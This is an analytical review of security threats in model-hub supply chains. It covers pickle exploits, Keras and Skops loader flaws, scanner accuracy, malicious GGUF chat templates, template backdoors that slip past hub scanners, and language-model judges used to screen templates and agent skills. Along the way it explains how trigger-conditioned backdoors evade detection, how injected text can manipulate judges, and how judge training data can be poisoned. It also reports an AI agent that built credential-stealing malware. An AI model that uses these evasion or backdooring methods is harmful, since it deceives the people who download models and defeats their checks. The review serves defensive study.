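Pickle files are still in use. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. PyTorch, the library that opens most pickle files, has reduced the danger since version 2.6 by blocking all imports by default except a short list of functions needed to load weights.

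A data-only format is also only as safe as the program that reads it. Keras, another machine-learning library, saves a model's structure as JSON, a plain text format for data, and offers a "safe mode" for loading it. Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader would accept the name of an ordinary Python function where it expected a layer of the network, and then call that function. They found six previously unknown flaws of this general kind in Keras and Skops, a library with a similar approach, and each let a model file run arbitrary code. They also showed that an attacker could distribute such exploits through Hugging Face without any of its scanners noticing. The developers have since fixed the flaws. (Protect AI reports that its scanner warned users about one of the Keras flaws before the public disclosure, so the scanners were not uniformly blind.)

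Safetensors therefore closes the route that attackers have used most, but it doesn't change how the model behaves once loaded. A safetensors file can contain a weight backdoor as easily as a pickle can, and a template backdoor sits in a different file or field.

### How well the scanners find malicious code

Qin and colleagues tested three pickle scanners on 715 files, 706 of them harmless. Hugging Face uses one of the scanners, PickleScan, for its import check.

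| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | False positive rate on those files |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The scanners' results differ mostly because they use their lists differently. Fickling permits a few built-in functions and flags everything else, including imports from machine-learning libraries, so it flags nearly every real model. ModelScan flags functions on a forbidden list and permits everything else. It produces few false alarms, but it could not process about 30 percent of the files. PickleScan combines the two approaches and wrongly flags a quarter of harmless files.

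The test used only nine malicious files, too few to estimate a detection rate, and Qin and colleagues chose them to expose weaknesses. Seven of the files couldn't be opened by any of the three scanners, because the scanners unpack files differently from the machine-learning libraries. ModelScan read the other two and missed both, while PickleScan flagged both. Published miss rates can hide failures to open files. Qin and colleagues, for example, calculate theirs only over the files that a scanner managed to read.

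Results were better on a larger set of malicious models in *PickleBall* (2025), where ModelScan missed 9 of 84, a true positive rate of 89 percent, and raised no false alarms. Most of the misses involved functions that were not on its list of forbidden functions. ModelTracer, which loads a model and examines what happens, missed 40 of the 84. The samples came largely from models that researchers had already identified as malicious, so scanner developers could have learned from such cases. Attackers with a new method have had more success. CyberScoop reported that the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code on Hugging Face, even though PickleScan was in use there.

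Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the 8,859 pickle files from the popular repositories in their study "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 files labelled "unsafe" by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr.

So every top-level alarm in the sample was false. But the scanners probably had little to catch, because the sample covered only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and a malicious model is likely to disappear before it becomes that popular. Nobody inspected the files labelled safe, so the miss rate is unknown. Still, a user who has seen "caution" on a third of popular files will probably start to ignore it.

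Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, to distinguish the two uses of a function. It follows the pickle's instructions as the real library would, but records what each risky step would do instead of running it. It then filters out the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which decides whether the file does anything besides load a model. In one malicious file, filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones.

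Its developers also assembled the benchmark and wrote some of the attacks in it, so other people's files may be harder to judge. The result still shows that a language model can judge code well when it has a narrow standard to apply. The only legitimate purpose of a pickle file is to rebuild a model, so anything else it does is suspect. Chat templates offer no such narrow standard, because legitimate ones insert all sorts of instructions.

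### A repository with no weights

A scanner for model files has little to inspect when the repository contains no model. On 24 November 2026, JFrog's researchers caught a new account uploading a fake version of Llama 3.2 that stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the attack, drawing on JFrog's report. The uploader had put malicious code in Python files specified in the model's configuration for the user's software to load, in two pickle files, and in the chat template.

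(JFrog is highly confident that the uploader was an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4 under the direction of some unidentified person. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware duly published the agent's own keys.)

Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Without weights, it had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to check. ClamAV scans every file, including Python files, but antivirus programs work best on malware that has already been catalogued, and this code was new. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

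Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to load Python code from a repository only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. This safeguard has also failed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generation with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code and loaded it at separate times, and between the two steps a repository could get its code run without permission. Hugging Face released a fix on 1 May 2026 that moved the check to the point where the code loads.

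### Code in a chat template

The chat template, the third hiding place in the fake Llama model, is the only one that GGUF files also have. Chat templates are written in Jinja2, which lets a template read the properties of any value it receives. In Python, a chain of properties can lead from a harmless value, such as a piece of text, to Python's internals and then to functions that run commands. This matters little when a web developer writes all of a site's templates, but llama-cpp-python loaded templates from strangers' files.

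The flaw Peng found in that library is listed as CVE-2024-34359. Version 0.2.72 fixed it by rendering templates in Jinja2's sandbox. The sandbox still allows conditions, loops and text, but it blocks any attempt to reach Python's internals and stops with a security error.

The template in the November 2026 attack was written to break out of the sandbox. According to ThreatRoundup, the sandbox in Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the attempt, but servers that render templates with plain Jinja2 are still exposed. Programs that don't use the library's sandbox have to sandbox templates themselves.

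Protect AI's rule for this threat, PAIT-GGUF-101, is now described in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*. The rule covers GGUF models whose template contains "potentially malicious code" that will execute when the model is loaded. *Understanding Model Threats* lists the possible consequences as theft of keys and credentials, malicious code on the user's system, and attacks on other systems from there.

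The page includes a short program that readers can use to test a template. It extracts the template from the GGUF file, renders it in Jinja2's sandbox, and reports a problem only if the sandbox raises a security error. It discards the rendered text, so a planted product recommendation would pass. The program is an illustration, and Protect AI's production scanner may well be more thorough. But the page's definition of the threat has the same limit, since it covers code that runs on the host and not instructions to the model in the rendered text.

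Protect AI's scanner has a rule for chat templates that addresses a real danger, so Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that Hugging Face's pipeline treats the template as trusted configuration data at every stage. But their poisoned uploads passed the whole pipeline, including the template rule.

Protect AI's rules for "architectural backdoors" in TensorFlow and ONNX models come closest to checking for a backdoor in the behavioural sense. These formats store the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. An attacker can add a branch that changes the output when a trigger appears, and a scanner can search for that branch because it is stored with the model. A GGUF file names its architecture but leaves the operations to the inference engine, so a scanner has no stored operations to search.

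Even that check inspects only the file. None of the documentation from Hugging Face, Protect AI, JFrog, Cisco or VirusTotal describes running an uploaded language model, sending it messages and examining its answers.

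## What hub scanners reported on poisoned templates

Two research groups report that their poisoned templates passed Hugging Face's scanners without a warning. The groups altered different kinds of file, though, and one published much more evidence than the other.

### The uploads

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face through the normal upload process. In the first version of their paper, they describe two files, one with the false-answer payload and one with the planted web address. Both passed the malware scan, the pickle scan and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. In the revised version, they mention "several" files, but their ethics statement describes only one.

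The researchers also published a screenshot of one upload, a backdoored Phi-4 model. It is stronger evidence than the count because it shows a finished scan with no flags, so the missing warning was not due to a pending or failed scan. They then took all the files down to limit the risk to others and to stay anonymous. Fogel had already published the scan results of one malicious GGUF file in July 2025, as evidence that the scanners look only for malicious code.

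Wang and colleagues write that Hugging Face's detection mechanisms "entirely fail" to detect their attack. The attack has ten variants, from two triggers and five datasets, but they don't state how many of the resulting templates they uploaded, when, or which scanners examined the files.

Wang and colleagues' test is still useful because they altered a tokenizer rather than a GGUF file. In an ordinary Hugging Face repository, the template is stored with the tokenizer's settings, separately from the weights. The template rule that Palo Alto Networks describes applies to models in GGUF format, and so does the equivalent entry in JFrog's threat catalogue, *GGUF-SSTI*. As described, neither rule would cover the file that Wang and colleagues changed. So scanners may have failed to flag the two groups' templates for different reasons. A scanner may have read the GGUF template and found nothing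 wrong with it, but never looked at the tokenizer's template.

### What a few misses can establish

If a scanner catches a share *p* of all template backdoors, and the uploaded files are a random sample of them, the chance that it misses *n* files in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A scanner that catches half of all template backdoors would miss two in a row a quarter of the time, and one that catches three quarters would do so about 6 percent of the time. A sample of two files therefore gives very little information about the detection rate.

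But these files weren't a random sample, and most scanners apply fixed rules that give the same file the same result each time, so the uploads work better as counterexamples than as estimates of a detection rate. One finished scan without a flag shows that no rule then in force matched that file, and uploading a hundred near-copies would add little. Neither group measured a detection rate, which would require uploading many templates with different structures and wordings and publishing how many the scanners flagged.

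Neither group reports a control, such as a template containing a known code exploit uploaded alongside the backdoored ones. A warning on that template would have shown that the scanners were checking templates at the time, and so had checked the backdoored ones without flagging them.

The researchers' caution also limited the test. The planted web address ended in ".invalid", which is reserved for names that can never belong to a real site, so a scanner that compared addresses with a list of known dangerous sites would have found nothing. A real attacker's address might be on such a list. The quick removal of the files also left no time for a user to report them or for a scanner with newer rules to check them again.

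These results come from one hub at one time. Fogel and colleagues do not say when they uploaded their files, and their list of scanners does not include VirusTotal. The scanner companies may have changed their rules since then. Fogel and colleagues published their code, though not the finished poisoned files, so other researchers could repeat the test on the current scanners.

### The argument from code to meaning

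Fogel and colleagues don't blame any particular scanner. In their view each one does its own job correctly, and none has the job of finding this kind of attack. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Hub scanners look for code that harms the computer on which the model runs.
2. A template backdoor uses only operations that any template may use.
3. The harm arises when the model obeys the text that the template adds.
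4. So the file contains nothing for such a scanner to match.

The scanners' documentation supports the claim about what they look for, but not the stronger claim, often made alongside it, that nobody reads the template at all. JFrog states that it extracts and analyses each GGUF model's metadata, which includes the template, to look for malicious code. Yet Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, tells people who scan their downloads that they have checked only "the half of the file that doesn't run". According to the abstract of a talk on template backdoors, published by the software-security organisation OWASP (2026), "almost no one inspects" the template, which may well be true of people.

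What JFrog looks for is another matter. For anyone checking a suspect template by hand, it recommends a search for strings such as "eval" and "exec", the names of Python functions that run text as code. A sentence telling the model to recommend a certain product contains no such string. (The list also includes "os", the name of a Python module. Those two letters occur in "eos_token", a name that many harmless templates use, so even this search needs somebody to look at the context.)

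The sample program from Palo Alto Networks discards the text it renders, but it would miss a template backdoor even if it kept that text. It renders the template without any conversation, so there is no user message to contain the trigger, and the branch with the attacker's instruction never runs.

The claim that a template backdoor uses only permitted operations is also correct. Fogel and colleagues' version needs loops, conditions and text insertion, which every program that renders templates must support. BadTemplate needs only text insertion. The sandbox that stopped Peng's code attack could block access to Python's internals because no legitimate template needs that access, but banning conditions would break most templates.

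A scanner might still detect a template backdoor that a sandbox can't forbid, just as a bank can flag an unusual transfer without banning all large ones. Every part of the backdoor may be legitimate while the combination is rare.

A poisoned template causes harm when a model follows its text, but a scanner could flag that text before any model reads it, just as a pickle scanner flags a dangerous import in a file that has not yet hurt anyone. The harm can also extend beyond the model's answers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a real campaign whose template made the model print a command that unpacks malware on the user's computer.

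The conclusion is therefore too strong. The file contains nothing that the scanners' current rules match, which is enough to explain why they didn't flag it, but a different rule might.

### An impossibility or a missing check?

Fogel and colleagues have given both answers on whether static scanning can detect a template backdoor. In the revised paper, they write that "static code analysis cannot detect" one, because a defender would have to reason about the intent behind the text. Two paragraphs later, they describe a scanner that looks for a simple pattern, roughly a test of the user's message followed by suspicious text in the system prompt, and say it "would have flagged both poisoned GGUFs in our evaluation". The first version of the paper was clearer, calling the scanners' failure to flag the templates a gap in practice "rather than a fundamental obstacle to detection". In a post from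 the same month, Fogel called the barrier "not technical but practical".

Taken literally, the two statements in the revised paper contradict each other, because the pattern scanner examines templates without running them, which is static analysis. They are compatible only if "detect" has a different meaning in each. A scanner can raise an alarm based on signs that usually accompany malice, as most security tools do, but establishing that a template is malicious requires someone to judge what its author wanted. The proposed pattern also includes typical phrases of injected commands, so it checks for meaning, though only crudely.

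The evidence for the pattern scanner is thin, though. Fogel and colleagues wrote the pattern knowing the two files it was supposed to catch, and they report no false positive rate on legitimate templates. They also acknowledge that an attacker who expects such a scanner can evade it. A scanner that required every element of the pattern would also miss the other group's attack, because a BadTemplate template never tests the user's message.

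Elliott calls the template language Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation. If so, Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine whether a given template will ever add a given sentence. But the theorem applies equally to ordinary software, and antivirus programs are still useful. A scanner only has to handle the templates that people actually upload, and it can pass doubtful ones to a person.

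Checking templates is also a manageable amount of work for a hub. A Hugging Face project listed on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, checked the templates of many public GGUF files for dangerous code. Its script downloaded only the beginning of each file, which contains the template, and not the gigabytes of weights. In January 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face, about 2,600 of them with distinct templates. If the rest mostly reuse the same few texts, a hub could check each text once. If a scanner flagged a tenth of the 2,600, people would have 260 to read, which is tedious but feasible.

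In Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, outside analysts have since searched public GGUF templates for anything suspicious. *Canary*, another outside audit, covered about 185,000 models and looked specifically for templates that hijack a model's behaviour without running code. It found 24 malicious templates and, by the project's own count, raised no false alarms. Nobody knows how many it missed, because the total number is unknown. Still, if a static check finds even one such template, that refutes the claim that static checks can't detect them.

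The evidence suggests that hub scanners miss poisoned templates because they don't check for them, at least when the backdoors are as plain as those Fogel and colleagues uploaded. This is partly by choice, since Hugging Face did not class the problem as a vulnerability when Pillar Security reported it in 2025. The evidence does not show that a check would keep working once attackers adapted to it.

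### Legitimate templates that resemble backdoors

A scanner that flagged every template with conditions would flag nearly all of them. Templates use conditions to distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's, to check whether the conversation already has a system prompt, and to format tool calls. Added system text, such as Qwen 2.5's default prompt, is just as ordinary. Fogel and colleagues point out that companies also put their own system prompts and safety rules into templates.

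Fogel and colleagues also wrote a defensive template that is structured much like their attack. It searches the user's message for the special markers that separate speakers, which an attacker can use to fake a system prompt. It removes any it finds and adds text telling the model to treat the message as untrusted. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, this template raised the average share of jailbreaks (messages meant to talk a model out of its rules) that seven models refused from about 61 to 73 percent. As with the Qwen template that looks for tags in the user's message, a scanner couldn't determine from the structure alone that this template is harmless.

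According to Fogel, many basic models can run on the inference engine's default template, but models that call tools, reason at length or process images and sound often need a custom one. A scanner that flags unusual templates would therefore raise many of its false alarms on new and capable models, which people especially want to download.

A scanner can do better if it considers the wording of a template's instructions. The same code can carry an instruction to answer briefly or one to answer falsely, but hardly anyone has a good reason to distribute the second in secret, so such cases are easy to identify from the text.

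Other cases stay hard even then. A shop could publish a model for its customers with a template that recommends the shop's products whenever someone asks about gardening. An attacker could put an identical template into a copy of a popular general-purpose model and upload it as a faithful conversion. A check that reads only the template must flag both or pass both. To tell them apart, a check would also need the uploader's description of the model or the original developer's template.

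## A language model as judge of the instructions

Distinguishing an instruction to mislead users from an instruction to be brief requires understanding English. A language model can do that far more cheaply than a person, so it's an obvious candidate for reading templates before anyone runs them. Researchers have tried this kind of screening on backdoors several times since 2024. The share of backdoors the judges caught ranged from almost none to all, even when the planted sentences were nearly identical.

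### From a template to a verdict

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function, *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*). *X* is the material to assess, *C* is the context that comes with it (the question, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples), and *R* is the result. Applied to a chat template, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program extracts the template from the GGUF metadata or the tokenizer's settings.
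2. The program puts the text into a prompt, together with a question and usually a short list of permitted answers, such as "malicious" and "harmless".
3. It sends the same prompt several times, because a model that samples its words at random may not answer the same way twice.
4. It turns the answers into a verdict by applying a threshold, for example by flagging the template if at least three of five answers are "malicious".

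The threshold for flagging a template can matter a great deal. Suppose a judge answers "malicious" 40 percent of the time for a certain poisoned template, and its answers are independent. A rule that requires three "malicious" answers out of five flags the template about 32 percent of the time, while a rule that requires only one flags it 92 percent of the time. But the lenient rule causes more false alarms. If a harmless template gets a "malicious" answer 2 percent of the time, the strict rule would almost never flag it, while the lenient rule would flag it about 10 percent of the time.

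Repetition only averages out the judge's randomness. Five queries about one template are still evidence about one template.

### GPT-4o and forty poisoned templates

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as their judge. They added their backdoor rule to the chat templates of four open models. The rule tells the model to give a fixed label to any text that contains the trigger. They made a version of each template for each combination of five datasets and two triggers (a word and a sentence), making 40 poisoned templates in total. For each template, they asked GPT-4o five times whether it contained harmful instructions.

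The table gives the percentage of the five answers that called the template malicious, first for the word trigger and then for the sentence trigger.

| Template | Film reviews | Spam | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 80 |
| Deepseek-7B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 |
| Llama-70B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
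| Yi-34B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 40 |

Only five of the 40 results are above zero. The mean is 7.5 percent, or 15 correct answers out of 200. Wang and colleagues expected sentence triggers to be stealthier than word triggers, but GPT-4o did about the same on both, with 7 correct answers out of 100 for sentences and 8 for words.

These figures are shares of individual answers, but a hub would need one verdict per template. Requiring at least three "malicious" answers out of five would have flagged three of the 40 templates. Requiring only one would have caught five, or 12.5 percent, which is still poor.

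GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the clean templates, so the lenient rule would have produced none in this test. This is weaker evidence than the 20 clean entries in the results suggest. The results list one entry for each combination of model and dataset, but a model's original template is the same for every dataset, so GPT-4o saw only four different harmless templates. A judge that wrongly flagged half of all harmless templates would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of the four.

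### Did the labels give the backdoors away?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the few successes came from the attacker's labels for the news and Amazon datasets. Labels such as "World" and "Health Care" rarely appear in ordinary chat templates, so they may have stood out to GPT-4o.

Their own results count against this explanation. The word-trigger and sentence-trigger versions for a dataset contain the same label, so a conspicuous label should make both detectable. But GPT-4o noticed the news backdoor only with the word trigger and the Amazon backdoor only with the sentence trigger. The encyclopedia dataset is even stronger evidence against the explanation. Its 14 classes include athlete, village, plant and album, which are all unusual words in a chat template, and GPT-4o missed every one of those backdoors.

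The results for the two Llama models are also odd. They are two sizes of the same Llama 3.1 release, and models from one release usually share a template. If these two did, GPT-4o received the same text for both, yet it answered "malicious" four times out of five for one model and zero times out of five for the other. This happened for both news and Amazon reviews.

Pure chance isn't a good explanation either. If every answer had the same 7.5 percent chance of being correct, a given template would get four or more correct answers less than once in 6,000 tries, but three of the 40 templates did. Particular combinations of template, trigger and label must have mattered, and the published results don't show why.

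### GPT-5.4 and nearly the same sentence

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and got the opposite result. Their judge was GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. They told it to act as an instruction security auditor, assess whether an instruction contained "a potential backdoor behavior or trigger-conditioned malicious behavior", and answer with one of two labels.

They gave GPT-5.4 backdoored instructions from three earlier attacks, along with clean counterparts, and repeated each query five times. GPT-5.4 caught all the backdoored instructions from the 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which uses word, sentence-structure and topic triggers. It missed 20 percent of those from each of the other two attacks, BadChain and DarkMind, in which the backdoor interferes with the backdoored model's step-by-step reasoning instead of directly assigning a label. BadChain plants a false step in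 the worked examples that the model is supposed to imitate. DarkMind's trigger is a pattern in the model's own reasoning, so it need not appear in the user's message. GPT-5.4 flagged none of the clean instructions.

The word-trigger rule in Chen and colleagues' test is the same conditional sentence that Wang and colleagues put in their templates, except for the trigger and label. Both groups took the rule from a task that sorts texts by sentiment; Wang and colleagues' texts were film reviews. GPT-5.4 caught the sentence every time, but GPT-4o missed it in all 20 answers about film-review templates with a word trigger.

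Those instructions were plain ones, and instructions that Chen and colleagues optimised against the auditor escaped it at rates of up to 100 percent.

### What could explain the opposite results

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues inserted their word-trigger rule into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and asked language models whether any sentence was meant to manipulate the output under certain conditions. Mistral and GPT-3.5 caught about half of the inserted rules.

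| | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Mistral, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
| Question | Does any sentence manipulate the output under certain conditions? | Does the template contain harmful instructions? | Is there a backdoor or trigger-conditioned malicious behaviour? |
| Text | Real assistants' prompts | Whole chat templates, including code | Bare instructions |
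| Sample | 198 prompts | 40 templates, five queries each | Number not given, five repeats |
| Word-trigger rules caught | About half | 8% of answers | 100% |

GPT-5.4 is more capable than GPT-4o, and that probably helped. But GPT-3.5 is less capable than GPT-4o and did much better with the same kind of rule, so the judge's capability can't be the whole explanation.

The question each group asked looks like a more important difference. Wang and colleagues asked about harm, and a rule that files certain product reviews under health care isn't obviously harmful. GPT-4o may have understood the rule and given a defensible answer. The other two groups asked about a condition that changes the output, which is what a backdoor is. Other research also suggests that small changes in a judge's criteria can have large effects. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which edits to a judge's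 scoring guide reduced its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9 percent, even though it still did well on the standard validation tests.

However, asking about conditions can cause false alarms that Chen and colleagues' test could hardly reveal. Their harmless examples were counterparts of the backdoored instructions, presumably much the same text without the planted rule. If these clean versions contained no conditions, a judge that objected to every conditional rule would still have got a perfect score. On real templates, that judge would object to the Qwen template that searches messages for documented tags, and to any instruction to answer in French when the user writes in French.

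The judges also read different kinds of text. GPT-5.4 read plain-language instructions, while GPT-4o had to find one English sentence within template code. The task for Zhang and colleagues' judges fell between these two, since the rule was one sentence among many, but all the text was prose.

Sample size makes the exact rates uncertain, but it can't explain the contrast. Chen and colleagues don't say how many instructions they tested. Every miss rate in this part of their study is a multiple of 20 percent, as they would be if each attack were tested with one instruction repeated five times. If so, a 20 percent miss rate means one wrong answer, and a judge that misses a third of the time could still get all five right. But a judge with a 7.5 percent chance of success would get all five right in only about two of every million sets of five.

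Finding the cause would require changing these things one at a time. The most informative single comparison would be to give GPT-4o the same 40 templates with Chen and colleagues' question. If it then caught most of them, the wording of the question would be responsible. A full experiment would test all eight combinations of the two judges, two questions and two forms of text on the same planted rules. It would also need many harmless templates that contain conditions of their own, because otherwise a question could score best just by making the judge flag everything.

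Until then, Wang and colleagues' poor verdict on LLM judges should be read as a result about one 2024 model and one broad question.

### Screening shared agent skills

Larger tests exist for agent skills, which are files of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to carry out a task. People share them through public registries, as they do models. *SkillVetBench* (2026) tested a purpose-built judge on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, and the judge classified all 100 correctly. With so few skills, its true detection rate could be as low as about 95 percent, and the share of harmless skills it clears as low as 85 percent. A language model with a plain prompt and no examples missed 26 percent of the malicious skills. Of the 19 skills that relied on prompt injection, the judge flagged all and VirusTotal flagged none, which supports the idea that a judge can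 detect malicious instructions that a malware scanner can't. *SkillScreen* (2026) used a small model trained for this one decision instead of a prompted judge. On a collection of 9,740 labelled skills, the model caught 95.6 percent of the malicious skills that used kinds of attack absent from its training, with a false positive rate of 3.3 percent.

How a judge is set up can matter as much as which model does the judging. In *SkillGate* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini caught only 18 percent of malicious skill files as part of a general-purpose scanner, whose cautious severity rules limited the judge's verdict. The same model caught 80 percent when it had a prompt written for the task and could read the whole file. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) cut the cost roughly tenfold by having a small model pick out the passages most likely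 to act as instructions and showing the judge only those. They found dozens of malicious skills in live marketplaces, including many that two existing scanners had missed. A judge would probably catch a smaller share of malicious chat templates, because malicious skills often steal passwords or run code from elsewhere, which is easier to recognise as wrong than a biased recommendation.

### Why a judge can miss text it has read in full

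The judge reads the whole backdoor, so any miss must come from how it interprets the text or from something the text doesn't contain.

Some payloads look harmless. One that Fogel and colleagues tested only asks the model to include a web address as a useful reference, and the harm depends entirely on who controls the address. The wording doesn't show who that is, but looking up the address might. The labelling rules in *BadTemplate* are similar, because assigning a label becomes an attack only when somebody relies on it, for instance to filter spam.

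Length and surrounding code can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Templates may have hundreds of lines, and Fogel and colleagues describe the few that their backdoor adds as syntactically indistinguishable from ordinary template logic, such as the code that formats tool calls. They say this is one reason people overlook the change, but it is less clear whether it also explains why language models miss backdoors. When Etteib and colleagues showed a judge only selected passages from skills, the detection rate fell slightly. It should have risen if the length of the files had been hiding the attacks. But skills are mostly prose, so this result may not hold for an instruction surrounded by code.

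A defender could reduce this problem by separating the English from the code before consulting the judge. This is simple for a BadTemplate backdoor because the rule is in every prompt. The defender can render the template with any ordinary conversation and give the judge the resulting system prompt. Wang and colleagues' task would then be much closer to the one GPT-5.4 did so well on. Fogel and colleagues' design needs more work because its instruction appears only when the trigger does. A program would have to collect each piece of text the template might insert and the condition for inserting it.

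The hardest cases are instructions that match a legitimate business rule word for word, like the gardening shop's recommendation, because the text doesn't show whether the people responsible for the model wanted the rule.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) measures how much this information can change a verdict. The judge read a one-page summary of how further training had changed a model's weights. The backdoor made the model replace one web host with another. The judge flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and in all 40 cases its first finding described the replacement correctly. When the researchers removed the lines of the summary that revealed the rule, the judge flagged none, so it was clearly relying on those lines. When they changed the judge's instructions to say that the replacement was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47.

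That is a sensible response to the new brief, since companies do move their websites. It also means the 85 percent detection rate depended on what the judge was told about the model's purpose. A hub that screens a template has no such trustworthy brief. The original developer's documentation would be good evidence of what is intended, but an unknown uploader's description would not.

To get more evidence, Chen and colleagues propose a program, not yet built, that would extract each conditional rule from an instruction and create pairs of test inputs that differ only in whether the condition holds. If the model's behaviour consistently became unsafe when the condition held, the program would send the instruction for further review. This would help with rules whose effects are visibly dangerous, such as insecure code, but a recommendation for the wrong shop would look as harmless in the test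 as in the template.

### Instructions aimed at the judge

In the formula *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), the defender writes the question and the attacker may have written the material. The judge receives both as one sequence of text and has no completely reliable way to treat only the question as instructions and the material as evidence. Instructions in the material can therefore influence the verdict.

Chat templates are awkward for a language model to judge because even harmless ones contain speaker markers and often instructions to a model. Fogel and colleagues cite research in which injected instructions worked better when they imitated such markers. A screening program should therefore pass a template's markers to the judge as plain characters, not as real boundaries between speakers.

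Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested how easily people can manipulate judges that grade answers. They wrote deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, coding and mathematics, then altered them with 15 kinds of attack to try to raise their grades. Like someone who uploads a template, the attacker could change only the text being judged, not the judge's question. Several attacks worked often across tasks and models. According to Al Masoud and colleagues' summary, the most successful attack worked about 70 percent of the time against GPT-4o, and rewording the judge's prompt could change the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

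Li and colleagues found that reasoning models were not consistently better judges. None of the eight defences they tried was best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and efficiency together. The defence that stopped attacks most effectively splits the text into different units before the judge reads it, but it also made normal grading much worse. Asking a language model to look for manipulation first gave a better balance, though it required an extra query for each answer. In their tests, a commercial judge run by Alibaba Cloud withstood the standard attacks, but more elaborate ones changed its grades.

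A committee of different models seems harder to manipulate than a single model. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study by Maloyan and Namiot in which attacks succeeded 50 to 68 percent of the time on average against open models and 27 to 44 percent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Against committees of seven models with different architectures, the rate fell to between 10 and 19 percent. A hub could run such a committee on a few thousand distinct templates, but running it on every message a model answers would be expensive.

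These experiments were mostly about grades, so the percentages don't carry over directly to malicious templates. Manipulation also doesn't explain GPT-4o's poor result on the BadTemplate files, because the planted rule was about labelling texts and contained nothing addressed to a judge. An attacker who does address the judge risks detection, because text about a template's own security review has no legitimate purpose in the template and is a good reason for a person to look at the file.

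The judge may also have a backdoor. Al Masoud and colleagues report on BadJudge, a study in which researchers poisoned the training data of judge models. Poisoning 1 percent of the data tripled the score of an attacker's answers when the trigger was present, and backdoored safety filters classified toxic text as safe more than 80 percent of the time. Someone who downloads an open-weight judge from a model hub to check other downloads has to trust that judge's weights and template too.

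## A language model as judge of the outputs

A judge that reads outputs doesn't have to interpret a template, so innocent wording in a planted instruction doesn't help the attacker if the instruction's effect on the outputs is obvious.

Before deployment, a tester can send the downloaded model a set of prompts and have the judge check the answers. After deployment, the judge can check answers before the user sees them, or an agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

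Whether it checks test outputs or live answers, the judge can catch a backdoor only if the trigger occurs and the judge recognises the result as malicious. A tester has to hit the trigger by luck, while a judge of live answers checks every triggered answer.

### The chance that a test hits the trigger

Let *p* be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and *q* the chance that the judge notices something wrong when the trigger is present. One prompt then exposes the backdoor with probability *pq* and fails to expose it with probability 1 − *pq*. If the prompts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *pq*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one hit is

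1 − (1 − *pq*)ᴺ.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and that the judge never misses. A test with 1,000 prompts finds the backdoor with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000 prompts. (When *pq* is small, the number needed for 95 percent is roughly 3 divided by *pq*.)

| Prompts with the trigger (*p*) | Judge's chance of noticing (*q*) | Chance of a hit in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 95% |
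|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 63% | about 3,000 |

The value of *q* depends on the model as well as the judge, because the model doesn't always carry out the payload. Llama-3.2-1B included the attacker's visible web address in 39 percent of triggered runs, so even a perfect judge would have a *q* of 0.39 for that backdoor.

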